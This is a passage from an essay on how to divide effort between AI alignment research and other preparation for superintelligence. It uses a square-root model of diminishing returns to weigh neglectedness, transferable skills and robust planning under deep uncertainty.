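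*Tough enough?* reaches no firm conclusion about robust satisficing. The method's track record can't settle the question, because nobody has yet seen the results of decisions meant to bring benefits over centuries. Planners therefore have better reason to use robust methods to find a plan's weaknesses than to rely on a formula for the final choice. The California agency learned which combination of events would ruin its plan, and this would have been useful whichever rule it used to choose a new one.

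#### Spreading effort too thinly

Caution can also lead people to spread their effort too thinly. Suppose a government has 100 skilled staff and ten worthwhile projects, each of which needs 20 people to achieve anything. All ten projects fail if the government divides its staff equally among them, but five can succeed if it puts 20 people on each of those five. A plan that prepares slightly for every future may have this problem, which doesn't show up in the table because its figures are based on the assumption that half an effort still does a lot of good.

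Ord argues that uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive has even more implications for a group's whole portfolio of work than for any one person's choices. A society can split its effort while each of its members specialises. One researcher might work on urgent problems in case superintelligence comes within three years, while another spends five years training for a career that will be most useful if it comes in 20.

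### Should alignment come first?

On the table's figures, people who are more than two-thirds sure that only two outcomes are possible have a good case for working only on alignment. Those who are less sure can still accept a more modest version of the dilemma argument, that other preparation has value but alignment work has more, so it should come first. This is the strongest version that survives the checks, and it doesn't depend on there being only two possible outcomes.

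Its main support is that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing, while most failures of law or economic policy would do far less harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a wide range of scenarios and finds that more of them lead to doom than to a world without scarcity. The number of scenarios is weak evidence about probability, for the reason Mogensen and Thorstad give. But the paper also estimates what society should be willing to pay to avoid catastrophe, and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety and alignment, even under fairly conservative assumptions.

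Also, few people can do alignment research well. If one of the best leaves to write rules for mining asteroids, that researcher may be impossible to replace, whereas many lawyers could write the rules.

Finally, almost everything else depends on survival. A treaty to share the benefits of superintelligence does no good if nobody is alive to receive them. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving, any improvement to life afterwards loses half its expected value. This is an advantage for alignment work, but the value of survival also depends on what life is like afterwards, and survival is worth less if a cruel dictator rules the survivors. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that large parts of the population could be worse off even if AI gives priority to human wellbeing in general.

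#### Diminishing returns

Even if alignment matters more, it may not deserve all of the effort. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising projects, and later ones have to choose from what remains. Suppose that the good done by each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times as much effort does twice as much good. Let alignment be *w* times as valuable as other preparation, and let *x* be its share of the total effort. The total value is

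*w*√*x* + √(1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* = *w*² / (1 + *w*²). If alignment is twice as valuable, it should get 80% of the effort. If it is three times as valuable, it should get 90%.

This partly supports the alignment-only version. When alignment is three times as valuable, the best split is only about 5% better than putting everything into alignment. When it is twice as valuable, the best split is about 12% better. Ignoring everything else would be a mistake, but not a ridiculous one. With stakes this high, though, even a 5% improvement matters a great deal.

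Returns might not diminish if alignment required one large breakthrough that only a concentrated effort could achieve. A half-sized effort might then be nearly useless, as in the example of the ten understaffed projects.

#### Different skills

The formula assumes that effort can move freely between the two kinds of work, which is true of money but often not of people. Suppose a treaty negotiator would be only a tenth as productive in alignment research as a trained specialist. Even if the specialist's work were three times as valuable as hers, she would do only 30% as much good by switching as by staying where she was.

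A foundation has more freedom than most workers because it can hire specialists in either field, so the case for putting alignment first is stronger for donors. It is also strong for students who haven't yet chosen a career and could become good at alignment research.

#### Neglected work

The best choice for someone deciding today depends on how much good one more person would do on each problem, given how many people already work on it. Mengesha accepts that "preventive investment continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk". But prevention, including alignment, testing and limits on how people may use AI, already gets most of the attention in AI governance. Plans for coordinating a response when prevention fails are much rarer, so more work on them may do more good.

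The square-root model shows how this could happen. Suppose 950 people work on alignment and 50 on everything else, and alignment is three times as valuable. Alignment should ideally have 90% of the people, but it already has 95%, so one more person would do about 45% more good by joining the smaller group. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in either field. Some work may also be rare because it isn't very promising.

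Alignment research may get too little money compared with what society spends on making AI more powerful. If so, the two kinds of preparation needn't compete for the same small budget, and governments could expand both.

Some preparations also belong to both groups. An agreed waiting period between models is a matter of law, but it gives alignment researchers more time. Better security keeps thieves from taking a model before anyone has made it safe, and independent testing can reveal a flaw that its developers missed. Someone who cares only about alignment still has reason to want competent regulators. Putting alignment first is good advice for a gifted machine-learning student who would be equally happy in either field, but a legislature can't do the research itself and is the only body that can pass the laws.
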